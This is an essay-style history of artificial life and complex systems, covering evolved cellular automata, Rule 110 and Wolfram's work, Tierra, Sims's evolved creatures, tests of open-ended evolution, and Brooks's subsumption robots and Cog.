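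A symmetry in the task explains why good rules should have a lambda near one half. Swapping all the 0s and 1s in a row also swaps the right answer, so the two symbols play equivalent roles. A rule with a lambda well below one half has more table entries that lead to 0 than to 1, so it will reduce the number of 1s in some rows where 1s are the majority. If that number falls below half, the row is now the same as one that started with a majority of 0s. Each step depends only on the current row, so a rule that handles such rows correctly will take this one to all 0s, which is the wrong answer. The reverse happens when lambda is too high. The argument is informal and allows small departures from one half, but the further a rule's lambda is from one half, the more rows the rule should get wrong.

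A hand-written rule supports the argument. Péter Gács, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin devised it for research on reliable computation, not for this task. Under their rule, a cell holding 0 takes the majority value among itself, its left neighbour and the cell three places to the left, and a cell holding 1 does the same on its right. The rule's lambda is exactly one half. It scored about 0.98 on the 1993 test, while no evolved rule scored above 0.95, even when Mitchell's group extended 16 of the runs to 300 generations. The gap is small, given that a rule's score varied by about 0.015 between sets of rows. On longer rings, though, only the evolved rules became much worse.

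The 1993 experiments showed that the clustering near one half is weaker evidence than it looks. Far more 128-bit strings have about half 1s than a quarter 1s, so mutation and recombination push a population towards one half even without selection. When Mitchell and her co-authors switched selection off, the population had largely drifted there by the tenth generation. The populations under selection looked different only after about generation 35, when the central peak split in two.

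The split came from a shortcut that the successful rules used. Some expanded any long enough block of 1s and sent the ring to all 0s if there was no such block, while others did the same with the symbols exchanged. This works fairly well because rings with many 1s are more likely to contain such a block. A rule that expands blocks of 1s must avoid creating them by accident, and a lambda somewhat below one half helps with that. The shortcut improved the genetic algorithm's results early, but the algorithm then could not find the more delicate balance of the hand-written rule.

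Mitchell and her co-authors could not explain Packard's clusters. They lacked his exact population size, mutation rate and some other settings. They knew he had penalised new rules that resembled existing ones, but adding a similar penalty made little difference. He had also added random rules during the runs and used a much higher mutation rate than they did, which they suspected had kept his populations from converging. Packard had not published the rules' scores at each value of lambda, so nobody could tell whether the rules in his two clusters performed the task well.

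Mitchell and her co-authors claimed only that the published evidence for the hypothesis had failed, and they left open whether computation and phase transitions are connected in some other way. That restraint seems right, because the majority problem was a bad test of the edge of chaos. Its symmetry determines where the good rules lie, so a cluster of excellent rules at 0.23 was unlikely whether or not the hypothesis holds for computation in general.

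### Particles

In later work from the same research programme, Crutchfield and colleagues ran the genetic algorithm 300 times, with no credit for partly correct rings. Nine runs produced rules that sent signals across the ring, a more impressive result than the original claim. Of the rest, 280 produced block-expanding rules and 11 produced rules that ignored the input.

The best of these rules first turns each neighbourhood into a solid region of whichever symbol is locally more common. Majority voting does much the same but gets stuck there. Under the evolved rule, a boundary with 1s on its left and 0s on its right stays where it is, but a boundary with 0s on its left and 1s on its right opens into a checkerboard of alternating symbols, which grows at equal speed in both directions. The checkerboard reaches the far end of the smaller region first and cuts it off, and the larger region then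 expands. Repeated over longer and longer distances, this process usually determines which symbol is in the majority across the whole ring. Crutchfield and his co-authors call the moving boundaries particles and say that the computation happens where they collide.

They tested the rules on rows in which each cell was equally likely to be 0 or 1. These rows are nearly balanced, which makes them the hardest to judge. The scores below are the share of rows that ended in exactly the right state.

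| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting among seven cells | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the same answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best block-expanding rule shown | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Best particle rule shown | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The shortcut works poorly on longer rings. A random row of 149 cells contains seven consecutive 1s a little under half the time, but a row of 999 cells almost always does, so finding a block no longer reveals much about the majority. The particle rule loses only a little accuracy. In *Evolving Cellular Automata to Perform Computations*, Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das (1997) call these rules the first examples of a genetic algorithm producing sophisticated emergent computation in such decentralised systems.

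This is strong evidence for emergence in the modest sense. No one programmed the cells to send signals, and the advantage persisted on harder rows and larger rings than the search had used. But the result appeared in only 3% of runs, and the best rules then known were still imperfect, scoring about 0.85 on 149 cells.

### Rule 110 and A New Kind of Science

Wolfram meanwhile spent most of a decade on *A New Kind of Science*, a book of about 1,200 pages that his own company published in 2002. It became a bestseller. Its main example was Rule 110, one of the 256 simplest automata. Under this rule, a cell becomes 0 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it and its right neighbour are both 0. Otherwise it becomes 1. Random starting states produce a regular background with many small structures that move and collide.

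Wolfram had suspected since the 1980s that Rule 110 was universal. Matthew Cook, who worked for him, found the proof in the 1990s and published it under his own name in 2004. Cook showed that colliding structures in Rule 110 can imitate a cyclic tag system, a very simple device that can perform any computation. It holds a string of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of other strings, which it cycles through one per step. At each step it deletes the first symbol of its string and, if that symbol was 1, adds the current string from the list to the end. With a list of 01 and 0, the string 11 becomes 101 and then 010. To imitate such a system, Rule 110 needs an elaborate starting row, with particular patterns repeating endlessly on both sides.

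Wolfram drew the Principle of Computational Equivalence from this and hundreds of other experiments. According to this principle, almost any process whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any in nature. One consequence is that the behaviour of many systems cannot be predicted without working through each step. Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility, which is close to Bedau's weak emergence.

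If Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence is true, a brain is no more sophisticated as a computer than a turbulent fluid or Rule 110, and Wolfram took seriously the saying that the weather has a mind of its own. He argued that no abstract property separates intelligence from other complex computation, and that human thought is distinguished by its particular history. The older hope was that simple rules would eventually produce intelligence. In Wolfram's view they already had, nearly everywhere, but this conclusion depends on applying the word "intelligence" to things that cannot answer a question or pursue a goal.

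### The critics and Wolfram's later work

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who had worked on cellular automata, reviewed the book with open contempt. He granted that it contained many true ideas, especially that simple rules can have complex results, but thought specialists already knew them. He considered much of the rest dubious speculation. In his judgement, the only new result of mathematical importance was the universality of Rule 110, which Cook had proved. Part of this complaint is about credit and does not affect whether the principle is true. The charge that the idea was old matters more, because universality in very simple systems, including Life, was well established by 2002.

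The computer scientist Scott Aaronson examined the book's treatment of computational complexity and physics. He used standard methods to answer some of Wolfram's questions about computation. In physics, Wolfram had suggested that a simple deterministic program might underlie quantum mechanics, with long-range threads joining distant particles to account for the correlations between them. Aaronson showed that no model of this kind could agree with both special relativity and the correlations found in experiments. His objection did not affect the book's work on cellular automata, but it challenged the book's largest ambition, which was to explain the physical world as the output of a simple program. Even a program that can compute anything may fail to explain the world if the way it has to run conflicts with what physicists observe.

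Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and a firm believer in machine intelligence, objected that however long Rule 110 runs, it produces more of the same streaks and triangles, which never develop into insects, people or Chopin preludes. A defender can reply that Rule 110 would compute such things from the right starting row. This is true if a computer can produce them at all, but somebody would have to supply that row.

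In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram played down natural selection as a source of biological complexity, but he has since given it a larger role. The Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* describes a model in which he mutates the 27 entries of a rule table one at a time and looks for patterns that last longer before they die out. The record lifetime stays level for long stretches and then jumps, often because of a single mutation. During the level stretches, many mutations change the pattern without extending its lifetime.

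In October 2026 Wolfram extended this into a theory of biological form, which he calls ruliobiology. *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful* (Wolfram, 2026) argues that irreducible computation supplies the "raw material" on which adaptive evolution acts, and that together they make a great variety of forms in some sense inevitable. This claim is more plausible than the one about minds, because simple rules do produce a great variety of shapes. Wolfram says the framework is not meant to model any particular organism. That makes it hard to test, since a mismatch with a real organism would not count against it.

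### Why universality is a poor sign of intelligence

Universality requires only signals that persist, some way for them to change one another, and somewhere to keep results. Many systems meet these conditions once they are large enough. Players have found that the card game Magic: The Gathering can carry out any computation. Conway told the mathematics magazine Plus that if you wired up a warehouse of electronics at random, "then probably you have got a universal computing machine", and you would only need to learn how to work it. This was a guess, but Rule 110 makes it look reasonable.

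The hard part of using the machine is finding the right starting state. If a Game of Life computer played chess, nearly everything that made it good at chess would be in the initial arrangement of gliders. The proof also doesn't guarantee useful speed. Cook's Rule 110 construction took exponentially longer than the machines it simulated. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a much faster construction in 2006.

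Mitchell and colleagues had made much the same case nine years before Wolfram's book. They wrote that programming Life to simulate a face recogniser would be almost no help to someone who wanted a cellular automaton to recognise faces. Similarly, knowing that a fluid could compute anything from a specially engineered initial state is of little use to a scientist modelling turbulence, because natural fluids are extremely unlikely ever to be in that state. They recommended studying what a system computes from its ordinary initial states. They also doubted that universality had been an important force in biological evolution, which probably relies mostly on much more limited abilities.

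## Artificial life and the search for open-ended evolution

Langton thought a program could be alive, and he wanted more from cellular automata than a number that predicted their behaviour. His 1987 workshop at Los Alamos, New Mexico, brought together people from several disciplines who had been studying lifelike behaviour separately. Steen Rasmussen, a physicist who attended, recalls in Scientific American's *Life Evolves. Can Attempts to Create ‘Artificial Life’ Evolve, Too?* that it felt like "coming home".

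Langton's case rested on the idea that life is a kind of organisation that different materials could share. In notes on the second workshop by the Apple Advanced Technology Group, he describes the field as an attempt "to abstract the logical form of life from its material basis". People replace most of their cells over a lifetime and remain the same organism, which suggests that the pattern matters more than the particular atoms. This doesn't show that the pattern could survive in silicon, because the new atoms are of the same kinds as the old ones. Horgan (1995) reports in *From Complexity to Perplexity* that if simulated molecules organised themselves into things that ate, reproduced and evolved, Langton would call them alive "even if it's in a computer".

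In 1990 the physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin forecast that a new class of organisms would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years. People would design the first ones, but these would reproduce and evolve into something else, and they would be alive under any reasonable definition. Farmer and Belin expected this to be the most significant event since the emergence of human beings.

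*Artificial Life* gives their reasoning. Computing power had been growing about a thousandfold every twenty years. They estimated that the brain has ten billion neurons, each switching at about 100 bits per second, and expected computers to match it by around 2025. An error of a factor of a thousand in that estimate would move the date by only twenty years, and a bacterium presumably needs much less hardware than a brain. They were far less sure about software, because small changes break ordinary programs. They also thought that most of the systems of their own day were probably not alive.

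The forecast runs from 2040 to 2090, so it has not failed yet. But it is looser than its dates suggest, because Farmer and Belin also wrote that in one sense artificial life had already arrived, in the form of computer viruses and genetically engineered organisms. They thought no one had yet made a self-copying program robust enough to keep evolving towards greater complexity, and that this was probably the central problem of the field.

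### Tierra

Thomas Ray, an ecologist who studied vines in the Costa Rican rainforest, had been thinking about such programs for years. According to Grow by Ginkgo (2021), a Go player Ray met as a graduate student at Harvard told him that writing a program that copies itself was "trivial". When Ray took his plan to Langton's group at Los Alamos, the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest thought it was hopeless. Random changes almost always ruin a computer program, and Ray knew little about how computers worked.

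Ray got round the problem by inventing Tierra, a computer simulated in software whose programs could tolerate mutation. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes two features that he borrowed from molecular biology. First, the language has only 32 instructions, and none of them contains a number. Second, Tierra uses patterns to direct jumps from one part of a program to another. In most machine languages, a jump instruction gives an exact address, which becomes wrong as soon as the code moves. In Tierra, a jump comes with a short pattern of markers, such as 0001. The computer searches outwards in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, 1110, and continues from there.

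Ray wrote the first program, an 80-instruction "ancestor," by hand. It finds the markers at its own beginning and end, subtracts one location from the other to get its length, and reserves an empty block of memory that long. It then calls a routine that copies its instructions into the new block one at a time. Finally it divides, and the daughter receives its own simulated processor. The process takes 839 steps the first time and 813 after that.

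Tierra's memory had room for 60,000 instructions, and each program in it received a small slice of processor time in turn. Once the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs. It usually took the oldest, but a program that made errors moved up the queue. Tierra also flipped bits at random, most often during copying, at a rate of about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Ray wrote no fitness function. Programs that copied themselves quickly and made few errors left more descendants.

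Ray started the system on 3 January 1990 and left it running overnight, expecting little. By morning, its memory was full of programs he had not written.

Some of the programs were parasites, which a single mutation can produce. Instruction 42 of the ancestor is part of the marker for the copying routine. If one bit of it flips, the marker becomes identical to the one for the end of the program. The mutant then measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those, leaving out the copying routine. The 45-instruction daughter cannot reproduce alone, but it can find and run a neighbour's copying routine, because Ray had protected each program's memory only against being overwritten.

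The parasites did not harm their hosts directly, but they competed with them for memory. When hosts became scarce, most parasites could no longer find a copying routine within range. Their failed calls counted as errors, so the reaper deleted these parasites, and the hosts recovered. Ecologists knew such cycles well from predators and prey.

Hosts 79 instructions long then evolved resistance to the parasites. Ray checked this by placing one 45-instruction parasite between two of the resistant programs. It reproduced a little and then died out, whereas parasites placed among ancestors persisted indefinitely. Resistant hosts dominated some runs for long periods, until a 51-instruction parasite overcame their resistance. Ray tested 14 other parasites of the same length against the resistant hosts, and none could invade.

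In other cases, a host exploited its parasite. When the parasite used the host's copying routine, the host kept control of the parasite's processor and reset it with the host's own location and size, so the processor made copies of the host from then on. These hosts, called hyper-parasites, drove the ordinary parasites to extinction. Programs of 61 instructions then appeared that could reproduce only next to their own kind, followed by 27-instruction cheats that sat between them and intercepted control as it passed.

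Ray's biological names are generous, but he also ran controlled experiments. He could save any program and restart it in a fresh memory with mutation switched off. In one experiment he began with 20 sizes of self-copying program, and eight survived after 30 million instructions. When he added a single type of parasite, 16 sizes remained after 35 million instructions, counting the parasite. This is only one pair of runs, so the result is suggestive at most.

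How much of this Ray supplied matters for the strong claim. He wrote the ancestor, including its ability to copy itself, and designed the language to survive mutation. He also let programs run one another's code, which parasites of this kind depend on. But he did not write the parasites, the resistance or the cheating, and he could not have listed them in advance. The doubters at Los Alamos had been wrong to doubt that programs could evolve by natural selection.

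### A digital Cambrian explosion

Beyond parasites, Ray hoped for a software equivalent of the Cambrian explosion, when animals diversified into most of today's main body plans about 540 million years ago. His 1991 paper already described Tierra's evolution as open-ended.

The longest runs in that paper, which lasted up to 2.86 billion instructions, did not support this. For long stretches, most programs stayed about as long as the ancestor. They then jumped within a million or two instructions to lengths of roughly 400 to 800, and grew no longer. Two communities died out, perhaps because longer programs picked up too many copying errors. Where conditions favoured small programs, evolution mostly made them shorter. The University of Delaware Messenger reported that the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. That is impressive optimisation, but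 it leads away from complexity, since a program in Tierra gains little by doing anything except copying itself.

Ray later conceded in *Evolution of Complexity* that after a rich period Tierra "inevitably" stops evolving for good, and that individual programs generally did not become more complex. In 1991 he had defined a living system as one that copies itself and is capable of open-ended evolution. Thirty years later he told Grow by Ginkgo that his creatures were "absolutely" alive, but his definition then required only copying and evolution. Tierra meets only the later definition, since by his own account its evolution always stops.

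Ray thought a richer environment might help. In 1994 a California Academy of Sciences magazine reported his estimate that a single computer complex enough would cost $300 million, so he planned to use spare time on computers across the internet instead. *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995) set out the aim of triggering a digital Cambrian explosion.

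The programs in the network version ran several processes at once, which Ray compared to cells. He designed the first programs with two types of cell. Two reproductive cells each copied half the program, while eight sensory cells each gathered data from a different computer and compared the data to find the best place to send a daughter program. Ray wanted to see whether evolution would produce a third type. In the first runs, errors in his sensory code made it useless, and selection usually removed it within a day. After he corrected the errors, the sensory cells survived and eventually split their work between two groups running different instructions, which raised the number of cell types to three.

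To Ray's credit, that result met a criterion he had set beforehand, but it was a very small step towards an explosion. Grow by Ginkgo attributes the end of the project to the cost of bandwidth, because the programs multiplied so fast. Ray gave a more basic reason in 2006, when Second Part To Hell asked him about expanding the project in *Interview with Tom Ray*. He had never tried to recruit the public because he was not convinced that a really large network would produce the explosion. The latest release on the Tierra home page dates from March 2004, and Ray moved on to the chemistry of the mind.

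### Karl Sims's creatures

The creatures that the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved in 1994 could be watched by anyone, whereas few people could read Tierra's programs. Each creature had a body of rectangular blocks connected by joints, and a network of simple processing units that read its sensors and moved the joints. Its genome was a set of building instructions. One part might describe a block, and a link from that part back to itself would repeat the block to form a tail. A single mutation could therefore add a limb and the circuits to move it.

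Sims placed the creatures in simulated water or on simulated ground and scored them on how well they swam, walked, jumped or followed a light. Some swam like snakes and others paddled with fins. In other runs, two creatures competed for a cube between them. Some seized the cube, while others pushed their opponent away from it. Sims chose every goal but designed none of these movements. The creatures sometimes met a goal in ways he did not want. Tall ones covered ground by falling over, so he let each creature topple before measuring its movement.

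For about two decades, researchers with vastly more computing power than Sims mostly evolved creatures that moved about as well as his and were not clearly more complex. The films had made it natural to expect that faster computers would soon produce something close to animals. Nick Cheney and colleagues offered a partial explanation in 2018. A change to the body usually spoils a controller that evolved for the old one, so selection discards the new body before the controller can adjust. Cheney's team got better results by temporarily protecting creatures with altered bodies.

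Progress was clearer in turning the designs into physical objects. In 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved simple crawling machines in simulation and made them with a 3D printer, though people had to snap in the motors. Twenty years later, another group used an evolutionary algorithm to design small shapes that could move, then built them out of frog cells. These "xenobots" swim, and some can gather loose cells into new xenobots. They are remarkable, though most of their abilities were already present in the cells.

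### "Fact-free science"

By the mid-1990s artificial life had a journal, admiring popular books and a base at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. The institute expected about half of its $5 million budget for 1995 to come from the federal government. Horgan's article, published in Scientific American that June, attacked the institute's whole programme. Among other things, he accused researchers in the field of assuming that because simple rules produce complicated patterns on a computer, simple rules must also produce the complicated patterns in nature.

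The best-remembered criticism came from the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, who had twice spent a week at Santa Fe. He called artificial life "basically a fact-free science". On his last visit, he told Horgan, "the only time a fact was mentioned was when I mentioned it". His complaint was that nobody was checking the models against organisms; he can hardly have objected to abstract models as such, since he had pioneered the use of mathematics in biology. The complaint fits Tierra, whose cycles of parasites and hosts resembled a pattern ecologists already knew and added no new fact about any living species.

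Horgan's own main argument is weaker. He relied on a 1994 paper in which the philosopher Naomi Oreskes and her colleagues argued that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true, because knowledge of such systems is always incomplete. That is correct, but it applies just as much to models of groundwater or the climate. Scientists routinely use and test those models, and a test can still show that a model is wrong.

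Replies from the field varied. Langton seemed to accept part of the charge and suggested that science might become more "poetic". Stuart Kauffman, a biologist at Santa Fe and a former student of Maynard Smith's, shared his teacher's concern. He said that at some point he could no longer tell the research apart from "really neat computer games and art forms and toys". The economist Brian Arthur blamed journalists for 90% of the exaggeration.

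The philosopher John Sullins gives a more considered defence in *Synthetic Biology*. He argues that all modern science depends on its instruments and partly constructs what it studies, so artificial life is only more open about its reliance on computers. This is a reply to anyone who thinks a computer is an improper tool for biology, but not to Maynard Smith, because a microscope shows something that was already there, while Tierra shows what follows from Ray's rules. Two groups of researchers gave a better reply by bringing in facts.

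### A test against the fossil record

Until the late 1990s, people mostly judged whether a system had stopped evolving by looking at it. *Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) proposed statistics that researchers could apply to both a computer model and life on Earth.

Researchers first choose a type of component, such as a genotype in a model or a family of species in the fossil record. Each component has a counter that goes up by one for each unit of time the component exists. If three genotypes are present and have lasted for 10, 4 and 1 steps, the diversity is three, the total activity is 15 and the mean is 5. The method relies on selection to remove useless components, so one that lasts has probably been of some use. Another statistic measures how much of the activity comes from components that have only recently lasted long enough to count.

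Useless components can also persist by luck. To account for this, the researchers run a "neutral shadow" of the model, in which births and deaths occur at the same times but chance decides which individual reproduces or dies. Only persistence beyond what the shadow produces counts as adaptive. They then classify each system by whether its adaptive activity is absent, stays within bounds, or keeps growing.

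Bedau and his colleagues tried this on Echo, a model by John Holland, the inventor of the genetic algorithm, in which agents gather resources, fight and trade. Echo's activity stayed within bounds, while the fossil record of the past 540 million years showed unbounded growth. The comparison isn't quite even, because nobody can run a neutral shadow of the Earth, and younger rocks preserve more fossils, which probably exaggerates the rise in diversity. Still, the finding against Echo rested on data from real organisms.

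Three years later, Alastair Channon reported that his system Geb had passed the test. In Geb, simulated agents controlled by evolving neural networks move around a grid, fight and reproduce, with no fitness function. *Passing the ALife test* classified Geb's evolution as unbounded, the first such result for an artificial system. Channon then concluded that the prudent thing to do was "to look for weaknesses in the test", and found two. *Improving and still passing the ALife test* mainly criticised the way the test allowed for chance. Channon changed the test to correct for chance in each component separately, and Geb still passed.

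Few people respond to a success by attacking the test, and doing so makes Channon's result more credible. But no finite run can show that growth will continue forever, and the statistics count adaptive novelties regardless of how interesting they are. Geb's agents did not evolve into anything like the animal life of the Cambrian. *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (Channon, 2019) examined complexity directly. The most complex agents kept becoming more complex as Channon enlarged both the world and the permitted size of their neural networks, but only logarithmically. Making both ten times larger adds a fixed amount of complexity, and adding the same amount again requires another tenfold increase. If that holds generally, a system can be formally open-ended and still never approach the complexity of an animal on any computer that people could build.

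### Avida and the evolution of a complex function

The other substantial reply used Avida, a descendant of Tierra. In 2003 Richard Lenski, a biologist known for his long-running experiments on bacteria, worked with Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami, using Avida to study how a feature that needs many parts working together could evolve if half of it is useless. Critics of Darwin have long asked this question.

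Programs in Avida copy themselves, as in Tierra, but they earn extra processor time if they perform certain logical functions on numbers they receive. The researchers rewarded nine functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they match, so 1100 and 1010 produce 1001. The language provides only one logical operation, NAND, which gives 0 if both bits are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. A program needs at least five NANDs to compute EQU and must store and combine the intermediate results correctly.

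Populations often evolved EQU when simpler functions also earned processor time, but not when only EQU did. No single simpler function was essential, because different populations reached EQU by different routes. The first program to perform EQU usually differed from its parent by only one or two mutations, but from the original ancestor by many. Some of those mutations were harmful when they first appeared.

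Friedberg's learning machine lacked such stepping stones. In Avida the researchers could supply them, remove them and compare the results across many populations, which biologists cannot do with the history of the eye. The findings are about programs, but anyone who says that gradual selection cannot produce a feature with many interdependent parts has to explain why it did so in Avida.

The study is less encouraging for open-ended evolution. The researchers wrote the list of rewards, and a program that performs all nine functions has little left to gain except speed. When they removed the intermediate rewards, EQU did not evolve.

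### After the peak

*The past, present, and future of artificial life* reports a search by Hiroki Sayama, who studies complex systems, for the phrase "artificial life" in Google's collection of scanned books. The phrase's frequency jumps from 1986, peaks in 1997 and then stabilises. The peak came two years after Horgan's article, so the criticism did not end the boom at once, though books also take years to write. The curve also lacks the collapse expected in a hype cycle. It has an even higher peak around 1821, three years after Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein*, so counts of a phrase should not be treated as a measure of research.

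Some of the field's methods did well under other names. *The death of artificial life*, a blog post from about 2002, found companies selling software based on genetic algorithms and scientists using cellular automata to model epidemics and forest fires. Rules for simulating plant growth had moved into computer graphics, but the attempt to synthesise life had gone back to the margins. Biologists also came to routinely use computer models that would once have counted as artificial life.

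The researchers who stayed in the field became more careful about what they promised. In 2000 Bedau, Packard, Rasmussen, Ray and five others published a list of fourteen open problems. The problems covered how life arises from non-living matter, what is inevitable in open-ended evolution, and how life relates to mind, machines and culture. One was to demonstrate the emergence of intelligence in an artificial living system, which Langton's generation had tended to assume would follow once the programs were running.

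Work on the list has continued in software and in the laboratory. Newer digital soups begin with random code instead of a hand-written ancestor. During the 2010s, the geneticist Craig Venter and his team put synthetic genomes into bacterial cells, which then reproduced. These cells are probably the nearest thing to the organisms Farmer and Belin had in mind, but the philosopher Carol Cleland compares such work to replacing a car's metal parts with plastic and calling it an alternative car. Stuart Bartlett and David Louapre simulated a handful of chemical reactions that could learn when a poison would arrive and make an antidote in time. The researcher Nicholas Guttenberg objected that they had built the capacity to learn into the model, and asked whether it would ever arise on its own.

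Kauffman now doubts that the field can achieve open-ended evolution. He told Scientific American that living things keep finding new uses for old parts. Feathers kept animals warm before any of them flew, and no theory could have listed flight among their uses in advance. He concludes that a science based on deduction cannot capture the process. His premise seems right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because researchers would not need to predict what an open-ended system will produce to build one. Ray built his system without predicting that parasites would evolve in it. But nobody has found starting conditions that keep producing such surprises, with growing complexity, with reasonable resources.

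## Insect-like robots and the plan for an evolved brain

Most of the creatures in early artificial life existed only in software. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted physical machines that could survive among people for weeks without help. Most robot builders at the time divided a control program into stages for sensing the surroundings, modelling them, making a plan and carrying it out. If any stage was missing, the robot could do nothing. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) proposed dividing the program by behaviour instead, starting with the simplest. Gat (1998) wrote in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that this set off "a firestorm of interest in autonomous robots".

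### A wandering robot, layer by layer

Brooks listed levels of competence numbered 0 to 7. A robot at level 0 avoids touching things, at level 1 it also wanders, and at level 2 it heads for distant places that look reachable. Higher levels add maps, then reasoning about objects, and finally plans that account for how those objects will behave.

Each level has its own layer of small modules, which run at the same time and send one another short messages. The builder gets one layer working, leaves it alone and adds the next on top. A higher layer can replace a message inside a lower one with its own, but the lower layer keeps running. Brooks called this design, which has no central controller, the subsumption architecture because higher layers subsume the roles of lower ones.

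His robot was about 17 inches wide and carried a ring of twelve sonar sensors. In layer 0, one module turned the echoes into a rough map of nearby obstacles, and another halted the robot if something was straight ahead. A third treated each obstacle as if it pushed the robot away, with a force that weakened with the square of the distance. A chair one metre to the left would push four times as hard as a box two metres to the right, so the net push would be to the right. If the total push was strong enough, a fourth module turned the robot and drove it away. With only this layer, the robot found an open space and stayed there until somebody approached. Two people could herd it through a doorway.

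Layer 1 picks a new heading about every ten seconds. It adds this heading, as a pull, to the pushes from layer 0 and sends the result to the motors in place of layer 0's command to run away. If the new heading points at the chair, the robot veers around it.

Layer 2 waits until the robot has been idle for a few seconds, stops the wandering, and looks for a long stretch of open floor. It then sends headings to layer 1 until the robot has travelled about the right distance. People who stepped in front of the robot made it detour, but it still reached its goal. Sometimes a sonar error put the goal behind a wall. The pull of the goal and the push of the wall then cancelled out, so the robot stopped. Because the robot was now idle, layer 2 started a new search, even though Brooks had written no rule for giving up on an unreachable goal.

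In a few hours of tests in a laboratory and a machine room, the robot didn't hit anything, although Brooks noted that the moving obstacles had "been careful to move slowly". He had finished levels 0 and 1. Level 2 relied on sonar because its vision program was not ready, and he had only listed levels 3 to 7.

By 1989 Brooks had applied the same method to walking. Genghis, a six-legged robot the size of a football, had 12 motors and 21 sensors. Lifting a leg triggered a reflex that swung it forward. Another module compensated by moving all the legs back a little, so the legs on the ground pushed the body forward. A further module made Genghis walk just by lifting the legs in a suitable order. Extra layers helped it over rough ground and made it follow warm objects such as people.

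### Brooks's argument from evolution

In *Intelligence without Representation*, written in 1987 and published in 1991, Brooks argued that a robot rarely needs an internal model of the world, because it can look at the world itself. He also inferred from the history of life that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move and react, because those earlier abilities took much longer to evolve. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish 550 million years ago, insects 450 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago.

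On these dates, about 87% of the history of life had passed before insects appeared. But for most of that time life consisted of single cells, which did nothing like what Genghis did. The step from the first fish to insects took 100 million years, while the step to humans took another 450 million. Elapsed time is also a poor measure of difficulty, because evolution is not directed toward intelligence, and earlier organisms may not have benefited from it.

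Brooks was more careful about the method itself. He admitted that there was "no a priori guarantee" that useful behaviour would always emerge from simpler units, as quoted in a historical review with the same title as his paper, *Intelligence without Representation*.

### Kirsh's reply

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied to Brooks in the same journal issue. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) took Brooks to be claiming that perhaps 97% of human activity needs no concepts. For Kirsh, someone who has a concept can pick out what different things have in common and combine that idea freely with others. Someone with the concept of red, for example, can think about red apples and red paint even when neither is in sight.

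Kirsh conceded that some activities need no plan. A person doing a jigsaw puzzle can try a piece in a gap and see whether it fits, and a correct piece never spoils a later move, so the puzzle itself provides all the guidance the player needs. Kirsh thought many more activities might turn out to be like this than anyone had supposed, and that building robots was a good way to find out.

He then listed five kinds of task that need more than simple reactions. These involve predicting what other agents will do, preparing for things beyond the senses, taking in information that does not depend on one's own viewpoint (such as a recipe), solving problems (such as how much paper will cover a parcel), and creative activity, including much of language. Many ordinary jobs mix these with simple reactions. Pouring tea may need only good reflexes, but putting out the right number of cups depends on guests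 who may not have arrived.

Kirsh also doubted that layers would generalise. A robot that recognises a Coke can by a red streak and a shiny circle cannot use those cues to recognise a coffee cup, although the two objects call for a similar grip. A designer can add a layer for cups and another for jars, but then the designer sees what the objects have in common, and the robot still cannot extend its skill to new kinds of object by itself.

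Some of this rests on Kirsh finding it hard to see how a robot without concepts could manage, which does not show that it could not. He also allowed that a machine might have concepts without containing anything that looks like a symbol, so a large enough network of simple modules might acquire them. His stronger objection was that robots that wandered and followed corridors did not prove that the same method led to higher abilities. He warned that in a young field it is easy to see early results as "compelling evidence for strong conclusions".

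Later AI has not developed in the order Brooks expected. Language models learned to write and solve problems without ever moving through a physical space. But he was right that moving around a cluttered room is much harder than it looks.

### Cog

Brooks moved from insect-like robots to a humanoid in 1993. *Building Brains for Bodies* (Brooks and Stein, 1993) proposed a five-year project to build a robot with eyes, ears, arms and a large parallel computer. The robot would learn to "think" by building on its bodily experience. *Joanna's Cog Page* (1995), a team member's website, gave the aim as something approaching human intelligence, "at least of a six-month old child". Brooks told MIT News in 1994 that he would know they had succeeded "when the graduate students feel bad about switching off the robot". People feel bad about much simpler things, so this would have been weak evidence of the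 robot's intelligence.

Brooks and Stein cautioned in the proposal that they could make only a small start on a few problems, and that the main benefits would come from trying to build the robot rather than from the finished robot. But they also included a chart that ran to September 1997. It began with eye movements and batting at objects, and went on to "proto language", "imagination" and "multiple-drafts emergence". The last term refers to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's theory that consciousness has no single centre in the brain. Scheduling an emergent property was rash, but it gave readers something definite to check.

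*The cog project* (1999) describes Cog as an upper body with 21 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) and a set of working routines that linked vision to movement. When Cog was four years old, Brooks told MIT News that a robot like the human-like character in Star Trek "probably won't happen in my lifetime".

In *Natural Tasking of Robots Based on Human Interaction Cues*, Brooks (2005) listed what his group did over the next five years. In 2001 and 2002, Cog learned to recognise its own arm by moving it and checking which motion in the camera image matched the signals from its joints. It could also reach out and poke an object, using 14 coordinated degrees of freedom. A year later, it used this ability to pick out objects that blended into the background. It swept its arm through the area, and if something moved, the motion revealed its outline. It also learned which way different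 objects rolled when it tapped them. A related robot, Kismet, could tell praise from scolding by tone of voice and answered with facial expressions.

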